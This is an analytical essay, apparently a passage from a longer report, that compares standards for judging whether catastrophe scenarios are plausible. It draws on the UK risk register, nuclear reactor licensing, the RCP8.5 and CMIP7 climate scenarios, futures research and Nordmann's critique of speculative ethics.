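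Officials had presumably kept the other scenario small because recent outbreaks, such as SARS, had been small. Requiring historical precedent excludes fanciful scenarios, but it also understates how severe an unprecedented event could be. The 2026 register partly corrects this by leaving the pathogen unnamed.

### Slow risks and AI

A five-year period suits floods and power cuts better than dangers that build up over decades. In 2023 the government removed some of these slower dangers from the register, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI, to assess them separately. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* called it regrettable that the new edition had no update on them, given how serious they were.

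The separate assessment, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, followed in July 2025 and covers 26 long-term risks. It gives no probabilities, on the grounds that the usual calculations work less well for lasting problems that affect whole systems. It draws on published research, workshops about possible futures and a map of how each risk could make others worse.

The analysis encourages organisations to do the same by combining several risks into a short story and following its consequences for 20 years or more. It advises against rejecting any idea as too improbable at first, but it also warns against overly utopian or dystopian discussions, because the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad. That warning is reasonable for a business planning its staffing, but in a study of global catastrophes it would steer people away from the subject.

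The entry on AI covers misuse in cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation and the design of biological weapons, as well as biased decisions, job losses and a possible arms race between countries. It doesn't describe a loss of control over AI. In the 2026 register, AI mainly affects how officials assess other emergencies. They have to show how it could make a sudden event worse, for example by automating cyberattacks and making them easier to launch.

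The government also has a set of AI scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, first developed in 2023 and since updated. The current five range from slow progress to a take-off that brings strong economic growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks", according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Officials use them to test whether a policy would hold up in very different futures. The scenarios need to be plausible for this, but nobody has to agree on which is most likely. The scenarios extend only four years ahead, so even the most dramatic one leaves out most of the period the criterion covers.

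### The maximum credible accident

From the late 1950s, the US Atomic Energy Commission judged proposed reactors by the maximum credible accident, the worst accident its experts considered believable. In 1962, the commission turned this idea into a calculation in its rules on where to build reactors.

For a water-cooled reactor, the applicant typically assumed that the largest coolant pipe broke and much of the core melted. In this scenario, all the radioactive noble gases, half of the iodine and 1% of the solid fission products escaped into the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. The applicant had to show that a person at the edge of the site would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid, in the next two hours. Most people receive roughly 25 rem from natural radiation in 80 years.

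These assumptions are less severe than they look, because the applicant could also assume that the containment held and leaked only at its design rate, often 0.1% of its contents a day. Half of the released iodine was expected to stick to surfaces inside. Only about one part in 48,000 of the core's iodine would then reach the outside air in two hours. If the containment failed and a tenth of the core's iodine escaped, the release would be nearly 5,000 times as large. Applicants didn't have to calculate the effects of that accident, because the commission regarded it as not credible.

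In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated for the commission that a large radioactive release from a reactor near a city might kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. A mid-1960s update for bigger reactors found worse consequences, but the commission withheld it until 1973.

In 1967 a group of experts advising the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission reported that the molten core of a large reactor could break through its containment. The maximum credible accident had assumed that the core would melt but the containment would stay intact.

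The same year, F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety engineer, argued that there was no logical way to separate credible accidents from incredible ones. An "incredible" accident often consists of several ordinary failures that happen together. He proposed plotting the size of each possible radioactive release against its probability, and accepting a larger release only if it was less likely.

### From a line to probabilities

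The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 did this kind of analysis in detail. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. His team started from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and followed each way in which the safety systems could then work or fail. In simplified form, the probability of a large release along one path is

P(release) = P(fault) × P(cooling fails | fault) × P(containment fails | fault and no cooling)

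The team estimated these factors partly from records of how often pumps, valves and human operators had failed, and then added up the paths.

This method changed which accidents looked important. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation, a small one breaks once in 1,000 years, and emergency cooling fails one time in 100 in either case. Small breaks would then cause ten times as many meltdowns as large ones. The study likewise found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that had dominated licensing.

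The 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of the worst accident in its summary, with about 3,300 early deaths, at one in a billion. An accident that is very unlikely at one reactor can still be likely across an industry. If 400 reactors ran until 2100 at the study's core melt rate, there would be a 77% chance of at least one core melt.

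The probabilities that replaced the line could be wrong. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

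Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but the containment held. This was a small leak made worse by human error, the type of accident Rasmussen's team had emphasised.

Severe core damage has since occurred in one large commercial reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, bringing the total to five in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one in 4,000. This is five times the rate estimated in the 1975 study, but the comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team analysed only two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design.

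Any test that sorts scenarios into realistic and unrealistic can hide severe events. Once analysts reject a scenario, they have little reason to work out how bad it would be, or to notice when at least one of several rejected scenarios is likely to happen. They may also accept only a mild version of a disaster because they assume that some defence works. Analysts using the criterion can reduce these dangers by recording why they rejected each scenario and which defences they relied on, and by keeping rough probabilities for borderline scenarios.

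American regulators still require nuclear reactors to withstand a fixed list of accidents, because engineers need a definite load to design for. Regulators also use probabilities to look for accidents that the list leaves out.

### What RCP8.5 assumes

Climate models can't predict how much coal, oil and gas people will burn, so climate scientists run the models with a small set of emissions scenarios. RCP8.5, first published in 2011, was the highest of four. The 8.5 is its radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing measures how far changes since pre-industrial times, mainly in greenhouse gases, have pushed the Earth's energy balance towards warming.

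To reach that level, RCP8.5 has carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use increase fivefold by 2100. It also has people turning coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short, as Hausfather, Peters and Forster describe in *On the death of RCP8.5*. In a simple climate model, RCP8.5 leads to 4.9°C of warming by 2100, with a range of 3.7 to 6.5°C, according to Hausfather (2026) in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*.

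In 2011, a tripling of emissions over 90 years didn't look far-fetched. Emissions had risen by 30% in a decade, and at that rate they would have grown more than tenfold over the 90 years.

Energy researchers regarded RCP8.5 as a high case rather than a typical forecast. It was at about the 90th percentile of their published "baseline" scenarios, which assume no new climate policy. The lowest baselines had emissions similar to those in RCP4.5, a much milder scenario from the same set as RCP8.5. The percentile is a rank among published scenarios, so it doesn't mean that emissions had a 10% chance of reaching the RCP8.5 level.

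Many climate scientists came to present RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the most likely result if the world did nothing about climate change. Hausfather and colleagues blame poor communication between the energy researchers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them without always knowing where they came from. The original 2011 paper may also have contributed, since it described RCP8.5 as a kind of business-as-usual case as well as a high one.

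The confusion over whether RCP8.5 is a worst case or business as usual matches the two readings of the criterion. Anyone who calls it a worst case is using the weak reading, that it could happen, while business as usual implies the strong reading, that existing trends will bring it about, which needs much more evidence.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* (2017) and related work, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that much of the world's coal might never be recoverable at a reasonable cost, so a fivefold increase in coal use might not be possible. Energy modelers had assumed that people could turn to the huge amount of coal in the ground whenever other fuels became scarce. The objection resembles a check under the physics condition, because it compares the quantity a scenario needs with the quantity available. But the amount of recoverable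 coal depends on prices and mining technology as well as geology.

In a 2020 article in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year because clean energy had become much cheaper and global coal use had levelled off. They asked researchers to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome. They didn't claim that moderate warming was safe, and they said the argument for cutting emissions had never depended on the threat of 5°C of warming.

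Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time, and they calculated that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5. They also found that RCP8.5 best matched the emissions expected through 2050 under current and stated policies. Another reason to keep a high-emissions scenario was that the standard scenarios left out some natural sources, such as carbon from thawing permafrost.

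Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on how Schwalm and his co-authors counted emissions from land use. Official projections of fossil fuel emissions alone were well below RCP8.5.

A match in cumulative emissions over 15 years is also weak evidence about 2100. Suppose annual emissions start at 40 billion tonnes in two scenarios, then stay constant in one and grow by 1.2% a year in the other, about the average rate in RCP8.5. The second scenario's cumulative total is only 10% larger after 15 years, but 74% larger after 85. RCP8.5 could therefore be a reasonable tool for studying the next few decades and still be a poor guide to the end of the century, when its most alarming results occur.

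If the trend condition is only an upper limit on technology, RCP8.5 meets it as long as there is enough coal. The scenario needs only coal mines, power stations and a way to make liquid fuel from coal, all of which exist. Hausfather and Peters objected that people were unlikely to choose so much coal when alternatives were getting cheaper. They were using trends as evidence about what people will do, which the weak reading of the criterion leaves open.

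### The new upper end

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven new scenarios that modelling groups will use in the seventh round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), which will inform the next report of the United Nations' climate panel. They judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", and cite cheaper renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent emissions trends.

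The new top scenario, High, has emissions "as high as plausible". The table uses Hausfather's figures to compare it with its predecessor and two other new scenarios. He ran them all through the same simple climate model because results from the full models are not yet available.

| Scenario | Main assumption | CO₂ emitted, 2024 to 2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2100 (5 to 95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
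| SSP5-8.5 | Rapid growth based on fossil fuels | About 7,600 | 4.6°C (3.5 to 6.2) |
| High | Governments reverse climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6 to 4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2 to 3.9) |
| Very Low | Emissions fall as fast as is plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1 to 2.5) |

The top scenarios of the three previous generations all led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming, so this is the first time the upper end has come down. In High, carbon dioxide emissions are still 55 billion tonnes a year in 2100, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5. High also leads to less warming than SSP3-7.0, the second-highest of the older scenarios, which reaches 3.7°C.

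Only part of this reduction comes from progress. Hausfather and colleagues find a gap of about 1.7°C between RCP8.5 and the path under current policies. They credit policy and technology with about 0.7°C of it, because the average baseline would have led to about 3.5°C. The remaining 1°C or so exists because RCP8.5 projected more warming than the average baseline.

The High scenario does not continue current trends, and Van Vuuren and colleagues say it isn't business as usual. In it, countries become more nationalistic, stop cooperating on the climate and return to fossil fuels. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries stop getting cheaper, perhaps because the materials become scarce and hard to trade. A scenario may therefore break with current trends if its authors can give a believable reason, which the criterion does not require.

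The fuel supply still limits how high emissions can go in the High scenario. The world burns considerably more fossil fuel in this scenario than the known reserves that companies could extract at today's prices and with today's technology. But it burns much less than the estimated total resources, which include undiscovered deposits and deposits too expensive to extract now. Changes in prices and technology could make the additional fuel extractable. This test is looser than the one Ritchie and Dowlatabadi wanted, but it gives other researchers a specific quantity of fuel to dispute.

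The low-emission scenarios have limits too. Emissions didn't fall after 2020 as the lowest of the older scenarios had assumed, so every new scenario exceeds 1.5°C for a time. Those that return close to 1.5°C depend on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, in one case 2,360 billion tonnes by 2150. The designers limited how fast removal could grow, a check on hopeful assumptions about technology that is similar to the criterion's check on frightening ones.

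They count a scenario as plausible if its likelihood is non-negligible, and they accept that this is a subjective judgement and that the real future could fall outside their range. They expect High to be less likely than scenarios nearer the middle, but they give no probabilities and leave estimating them to other researchers.

Some critics think the highest scenario is still too high. *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that emissions won't plausibly double or triple this century, and quotes a climate scientist who complained that the preprint's High scenario was still close to RCP8.5. This criticism applies less to the final version, in which emissions in 2100 are only about a third above today's. Critics can still doubt that so many governments would reverse their policies and keep them reversed for 75 years.

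President Trump took the change as proof that the United Nations had been "WRONG" all along. Anyone who uses a test based on current trends should expect this accusation, because the test's results can change as the trends do.

### How the standards compare with the criterion

The table compares the standards with the criterion. The most striking difference is the time horizon, since only the climate scenarios extend to 2100.

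| Standard | Time horizon | Evidence required | Probability | New technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The criterion | To 2100 | No conflict with known physics or current technological trends | None | Allowed if trends would deliver it by 2100 |
| Reasonable worst case | Two or five years | Data, intelligence or precedent, with expert challenge | A score from 1 to 5, after leaving out extremes | Considered mainly where it changes a known emergency |
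| Maximum credible accident | Operating life of the reactor | Engineering calculations for an assumed accident | None, only a line between credible and incredible | Limited to the proposed reactor |
| CMIP7 scenarios | To 2100, with extensions to 2500 | A consistent story within limits on fuel, technology and policy | None, only a judgement of plausibility | Faster or slower progress in energy and carbon removal |

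The choice of end date also matters for climate scenarios, because warming that is implausible by 2100 may be plausible by 2150. Hausfather and colleagues report that the High scenario roughly matches the old RCP8.5 by 2150, even if emissions level off or fall slightly after 2100. Under the Medium scenario, Hausfather gives a one-in-four chance of more than 4°C of warming by then. Because the time left until 2100 keeps shrinking, Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modelling groups to run every scenario to at least 2150.

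### The case for studying extremes

Luke Kemp and ten co-authors argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They wanted research on warming of 3°C or more, and whether it could lead to societal collapse or even human extinction. They argued that even a small chance of such losses matters, and that nobody can judge the chance without studying how the losses would happen. They did not claim that these outcomes were likely.

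Kemp and his co-authors argued that the chance of a climate catastrophe was not negligible. Emissions could be higher than expected, and the climate could respond more strongly to them. One modelling study suggested that at very high levels of carbon dioxide, some low clouds that reflect sunlight could break up, adding about 8°C of warming. Climate damage might also spread through society, for example if crop failures led to war. They proposed research on whether warming could cause mass extinctions, how it could kill large numbers of people, how damage could spread between societies, and how to assess these risks together with other global dangers.

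Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers should not overstate catastrophic risks either. They pointed out that studies of climate impacts already relied heavily on implausible emissions scenarios. The criticism applies to some of the evidence in *Climate Endgame*. One of the paper's most striking figures, that about 2 billion people could live in extremely hot areas by 2070, came from SSP3-7.0, an emissions scenario that is above the new range.

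But capping emissions at a lower level doesn't rule out high warming, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* says that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new top scenario. Hausfather and colleagues put the chance at about 2% under a preliminary version of Medium, a lower scenario.

Suppose, for illustration, that the world has a 90% chance of following Medium and a 10% chance of following High, and that the chance of more than 4°C is 2% under Medium and 12% under High. The total is then

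0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.03

or 3%. Medium contributes 1.8 percentage points of this and High only 1.2. With these numbers, most of the danger of extreme warming comes from ordinary emissions and an unlucky climate response. A researcher who wants to study a 4°C world doesn't need RCP8.5 to justify it.

Extreme warming is also only the first step towards the catastrophes that concern Kemp and his co-authors. The later steps, from crop failures to war or collapse, depend on how societies respond, which the new scenarios alone can't show. Van Vuuren and colleagues left out the effects of climate change on people so that other researchers could add them without counting them twice. In the High scenario, the world economy therefore keeps burning fossil fuels until 2100 as if the warming did it no harm.

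## Plausibility in futures research and the philosophy of technology

Like climate scientists, many futures researchers call a scenario plausible without giving its probability. They have worked this way for decades, building scenarios to help governments, companies and armies plan. Some philosophers of technology make the more basic objection that imagined futures get too much attention, however carefully people construct them.

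### What makes a scenario plausible

The oil company Shell, a pioneer of scenario planning, avoided using probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s. The probabilities in a complete list of outcomes have to add up to 1, and Shell's planners didn't think anyone could write such a list for the distant future. Other methods need probabilities. In cross-impact analysis, for example, planners estimate how much one event would change the probability of another.

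Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle to support the use of plausibility. Shackle measured how surprised a person would be if an event happened. The scale runs from no surprise, if she sees nothing to prevent the event, to a maximum, if she considers it impossible. These degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding a scenario doesn't make the others less plausible.

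Surprise also combines differently from probability. If s(A) is the surprise attached to an event A, then

s(A and B) = the larger of s(A) and s(B given A)

s(A or B) = the smaller of s(A) and s(B)

A story is therefore only as surprising as its most surprising step. The ten-step story with an 80% chance at each step counts as plausible, although its probability is only 11%. The second rule has the opposite effect. It makes the five independent 3% routes to catastrophe no less surprising together than any one of them, although their combined probability is 14%. Plausibility in Shackle's sense shows whether anything seems to prevent a scenario, but it can't be used to add up small risks.

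In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), Ramírez and Selin questioned the sharp line between plausibility and probability. They tentatively concluded that some distinctions the field had accepted for decades were unproductive. The two ideas are hard to separate in practice, because few people would call a scenario plausible if they also thought it had almost no chance of happening. The designers of the new climate scenarios accept this when they define plausible as having a non-negligible likelihood.

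Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, distinguish plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability. They call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable", and illustrate their approach with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Suppose one such scenario had the city losing most of its water. Evidence that this could occur might include a precedent, such as past droughts; a present-day example, such as other cities that have nearly run dry; and a causal path, based on what hydrologists know about the rivers that supply Phoenix.

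The criterion requires none of this evidence. It admits any scenario that physics or the state of technology doesn't rule out, whereas Wiek and colleagues want positive reasons to think the scenario could happen. The scenario in which every nuclear-armed government bombs its own capital meets the criterion, but nobody could offer much such evidence for it.

Strictly requiring a precedent would exclude too many scenarios, because most global catastrophes would be the first of their kind. A causal path with a partial precedent is a more reasonable requirement. For example, nobody has seen smoke from burning cities cause a worldwide famine, but volcanic eruptions have dimmed the sun and ruined harvests.

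Urueña López (2019) points out in *Understanding "plausibility"* that futures researchers generally treat plausibility as necessary for a good scenario but don't agree on what it means or how to test it. In his account, plausibility both limits the scenarios that people consider, as the test of trends and physics does, and helps people think about the future. Urueña López (2022), in *Anticipation and responsible innovation*, also stresses that exercises in thinking about the future depend on their context, so a judgement of plausibility reflects who makes it and for what purpose.

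Suppose a government asks a plant scientist and a grain trader whether an engineered crop disease could cause a worldwide famine. The scientist doubts it, because no single disease attacks wheat, rice and maize. The trader thinks losing one crop would be enough, because frightened governments would ban exports of the others. Their disagreement reveals an assumption about trade that neither half of the criterion covers. But a different panel might reach a different verdict, and nobody could say which was right.

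### Checking that the parts fit together

A scenario can also fail because its parts contradict each other. A world in which one person holds all political power and society has no hierarchy breaks no physical law and needs no new technology, but the two conditions cannot both be true. Futures researchers use a method called cross-consistency assessment to find such contradictions.

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used the method to imagine human technology 1,000 years from now. Their purpose was to give astronomers a wider idea of what signs of technology to look for on other planets. They described a future society by three features:

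- its economy, with scarce or abundant resources
- its politics, with power held by one, a few, all or none
- its social structure, hierarchical or distributed

This gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. They described technology by five features, including how much it overlaps with the living world and whether anyone plans its development. These have 5, 4, 2, 3 and 3 possible values, which gives 360 combinations. Together the two sets give 16 × 360 = 5,760 possible futures.

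Next they scored each pair of values from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). They kept a combination only if every pair in it scored high enough. They had the language model Claude draft arguments for and against each pair, but they corrected its mistakes and decided the scores themselves.

| Step | Combinations before | Rule | Combinations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 16 | Every pair scores 2 or 3 | 3 |
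| Technology | 360 | Every pair scores 3 | 11 |
| Society with technology | 3 × 11 = 33 | The two suit each other | 16 |
| Grouping | 16 | Merge those with similar technology | 10 |

The third step rejects 17 of the 33 futures, but the fourth and last step only merges similar ones, so the drop from 33 to 10 overstates how many were rejected.

The number of surviving technology combinations depends heavily on where the team set the pass mark. Each combination contains ten pairs, and one low score eliminates it. The team kept 63 of the 113 technology pairs, or 56%. If pairs passed independently at that rate, only about one of the 360 combinations would survive (360 × 0.56¹⁰). At a pass rate of 80%, about 39 would. In fact 11 survived, more than the first estimate, because compatible values tend to cluster, but a more lenient pass mark could still have produced a much longer list. Haqq-Misra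 and colleagues applied a stricter mark to technology than to society, and noted that a shorter list would make the later analysis easier.

The third step relies even more on judgement. The team summed up each society and each type of technology in a "myth", then judged each pairing of a society's myth with a technology's myth either compatible or incompatible. They rejected every future that combined an autocratic "philosopher-king" with "planetary engineering". Another team might think an autocrat was the ruler most likely to order such a project.

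Probability also indirectly affects which scenarios are built. Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that their ten scenarios imply no judgement about likelihood, but they removed some pairs of technology values for being "inconsistent or unlikely".

Researchers who study catastrophes could use this method, but not its results. The team assumed that humans had not gone extinct. Their scores also eliminated every future with no global political order, the setting of many stories about collapse. Some of the remaining futures include a transformed Mars, which may be consistent after 1,000 years but would fail the trend condition for 2100.

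When a catastrophe scenario combines a story with numbers, it would be useful to check that the two are consistent. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio*, a paper from Stanford University, combines them for five disasters set before 2075. In its climate story, only 20% of the 2025 population is left. But its economic model mostly represents a shock as slower growth, and even a "high" impact changes the growth rate by 50%. If the climate story follows that rule, an economy that had been growing at 3% a year would still grow at 1.5% while 80% of its people died.

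In the same model, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years, but three to five at once could put humanity on a path to extinction. The paper warns that these results rest on many assumptions. The mismatch between the story and the model is another reason for caution, and applying the criterion would not reveal it.

### Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that some scenarios don't deserve this much work. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised ethicists who were debating whether nanotechnology should make people immortal or connect their minds to machines. He objected to supporters and opponents alike, because both treated these technologies as if they were about to arrive. His argument has four premises:

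1. Speculative ethicists begin with a technology that is merely possible and end by treating its consequences as a problem that people must deal with now.
2. Their evidence that the technology will arrive is too weak to justify that step.
3. Ethical attention is scarce, so people who spend it on incredible futures neglect present problems.
4. Nobody can say intelligibly what it would mean to improve human beings as a whole, so the questions have no clear meaning.

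He concludes that ethicists should stop asking what the future will bring and ask why anyone should now accept a particular promise about it.

The debate about ageing illustrates the first premise. Nordmann accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But he sees people drop the "if" and claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. They thereby turn a remote possibility into a duty to fund the research.

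For the second premise, he attacks the habit of extending Moore's law from computer chips to all technology. One of his examples is a workshop on devices that let completely paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the workshop's draft minutes, patients might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

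These two figures could support almost any forecast. If the speed had kept growing twentyfold every four years, patients would have reached about 180,000 letters a minute in 2020, more than 200 times as fast as speech. If it had risen by the same amount each year, they would have reached about 22 letters a minute.

Nordmann also argues that no trend leads from operating a spelling device to transmitting thoughts, because nobody knows whether thoughts are objects that a machine could find in the brain. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, the faster being about half the speed of normal speech. The implants decode signals for moving the speech muscles, so his distinction still holds, although patients have gained much of the practical benefit the workshop hoped for.

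Another part of the second premise concerns the burden of proof. In 2006 Nick Bostrom wrote that assuming AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty, but this is too strong, because someone can consider a possibility without giving it even odds.

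His examples for the third premise include deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors use implanted electrodes to treat tremors and severe depression. Switching the electrodes on or off already changes patients' movements and moods, which raises questions about dependence and control. He thinks imagined mind-reading machines distract people from this treatment, just as talk of molecular factories distracts them from new materials, even though few twentieth-century technologies mattered more than plastics.

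The fourth premise is the most abstract. People can easily imagine a stronger or longer-lived body because they think of one feature at a time. But Nordmann doubts that anyone can judge whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi, and wonders whether a crowd of Gandhis would start fighting each other.

He accepts improbable scenarios when philosophers use them to explore their values and don't present them as forecasts. He also accepts extrapolation when a scenario underlies research that someone is funding now. He contrasts speculative ethics with the response to global warming. The warming required no new inventions, and people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than writing an ethics for life under water.

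### Roache's reply and later defences

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the amount of speculation is a distraction. She thought that ethicists should concentrate on the problems where their work best promotes what is valuable, even if those problems aren't current or the most likely to arise. Preparing for an unlikely outcome can be worthwhile if it is bad enough. She also warned that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics.

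This answers the third premise well, because attention is scarce whether or not a problem is speculative, and some present problems are trivial. It answers the second less well, because Roache needs at least a rough probability to weigh an unlikely outcome against a likely one, and Nordmann objects that for some technologies nobody has a sound basis for estimating one. If Roache accepts any number at all, she is open to Pascal's mugging.

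The philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts speculation about new technologies, but only if people make clear what kind of knowledge supports it. He prefers to call the result explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics, since people can't yet use it to decide what to do.

More recently, *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (Johnson and Romanis, 2023) has defended speculation as a way to understand the present. One of its examples is the artificial placenta. No existing device can replace pregnancy, but other scholars have imagined one in use today. In one account, white women can choose it, while doctors coerce black women into using it. The scenario makes existing inequalities in maternity care easier to see. Similarly, someone who asks how people would survive a year without harvests soon has to ask how much food countries store now.

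These cases weaken the third premise because the imagined future draws attention *to* a present problem. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* makes the related point that speculation about computing can raise questions nobody would otherwise ask. But Johnson and Romanis make it a condition that researchers examine their own assumptions and avoid technological determinism, so researchers should not write as if the device were certain to arrive.

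The same dispute has returned over AI. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI already poses risks. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such talk distracts people from present harms. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or praised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe did.

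This is evidence against the third premise as a claim about public opinion. It doesn't show that research budgets or legislators' time can expand in the same way. It also doesn't address the critics' other complaint, that AI extinction scenarios rest on too little evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki's demand for separate evidence at each step answers that complaint better, because it shows which steps are still speculative.

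### How far the criterion meets Nordmann's objections

The criterion deals best with the second of the four premises. Nordmann separates what the laws of nature don't forbid from what people can build, and so does the trend condition. But the condition relies on the kind of trend curves he distrusts. If "continuing trends" includes continued invention, the machines he complained about could even meet the condition. An analyst can answer him only by extending a trend in the capability the scenario needs, so a record of spelling speeds, for example, is not evidence about reading thoughts.

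The criterion avoids the error in the first premise only on the weak reading, where passing means that a scenario could happen. The word "realistic" makes this easy to forget. A reader who sees a list of realistic catastrophes may assume that they will happen, especially if the list omits the conditions attached to each.

The criterion does not affect the third premise, because it doesn't determine how to divide attention between a realistic catastrophe and a present injustice. The fourth premise hardly applies to most catastrophes, since nobody needs a new idea of human nature to see that mass starvation is bad. It applies more strongly to one part of the definition of existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential, because to recognise that loss someone has to decide now what humanity could and should become.

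### Grounds for precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may act against a serious threat before scientists are certain about it. It needs a minimum standard of evidence, or it would justify action against anything. In 2000 the European Commission defined that standard as "reasonable grounds for concern", based on a preliminary scientific evaluation.

This standard is stricter than the criterion because it requires evidence of a possible harm, not just an absence of conflict with physics. But it also covers harms that aren't global and technologies that are already on sale. Roache objected to versions of the principle that consider only credible threats, because they can ignore an unlikely disaster that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would include.

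Émile Torres proposes a much more selective test for "Great Challenges", which must be significant, urgent and unavoidable. Torres names three: environmental damage, the spread of highly destructive technology to many people, and AI that surpasses human intelligence but does not share human values.

A test of this kind helps to set priorities, which the criterion can't do. Unavoidability is the hardest part to establish, because it comes close to the strong reading of the criterion. A threat that looks unavoidable may still depend on choices, as the slow spread of nuclear weapons showed.

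These standards can give very different results for a scenario in which mirror bacteria escape from a laboratory. The biologists who warned about such organisms in 2024 thought that making them was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. That leaves plenty of time before 2100, so the scenario provisionally passes the criterion, although scientists could decide never to make the bacteria.

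| Standard | What a scenario needs | Escape of mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion | No conflict with known physics, and technology that trends would deliver by 2100 | Passes provisionally |
| Wiek and colleagues | Enough evidence that it could occur | Arguable, because the biology is known but there is no precedent |
| Urueña López | A judgement of plausibility by particular people for a particular use | Depends on who judges and why |
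| Cross-consistency assessment | No parts that contradict each other | Passes, unless the story also includes a fully effective worldwide ban |
| Nordmann | A link to current research or a present problem | Passes as a question about what to fund now, but fails as ethics for a world after the disaster |
| Precautionary principle | Reasonable grounds for concern | Passes |
| Torres's test | Significance, urgency and unavoidability | Fails, because scientists can choose not to make the bacteria |
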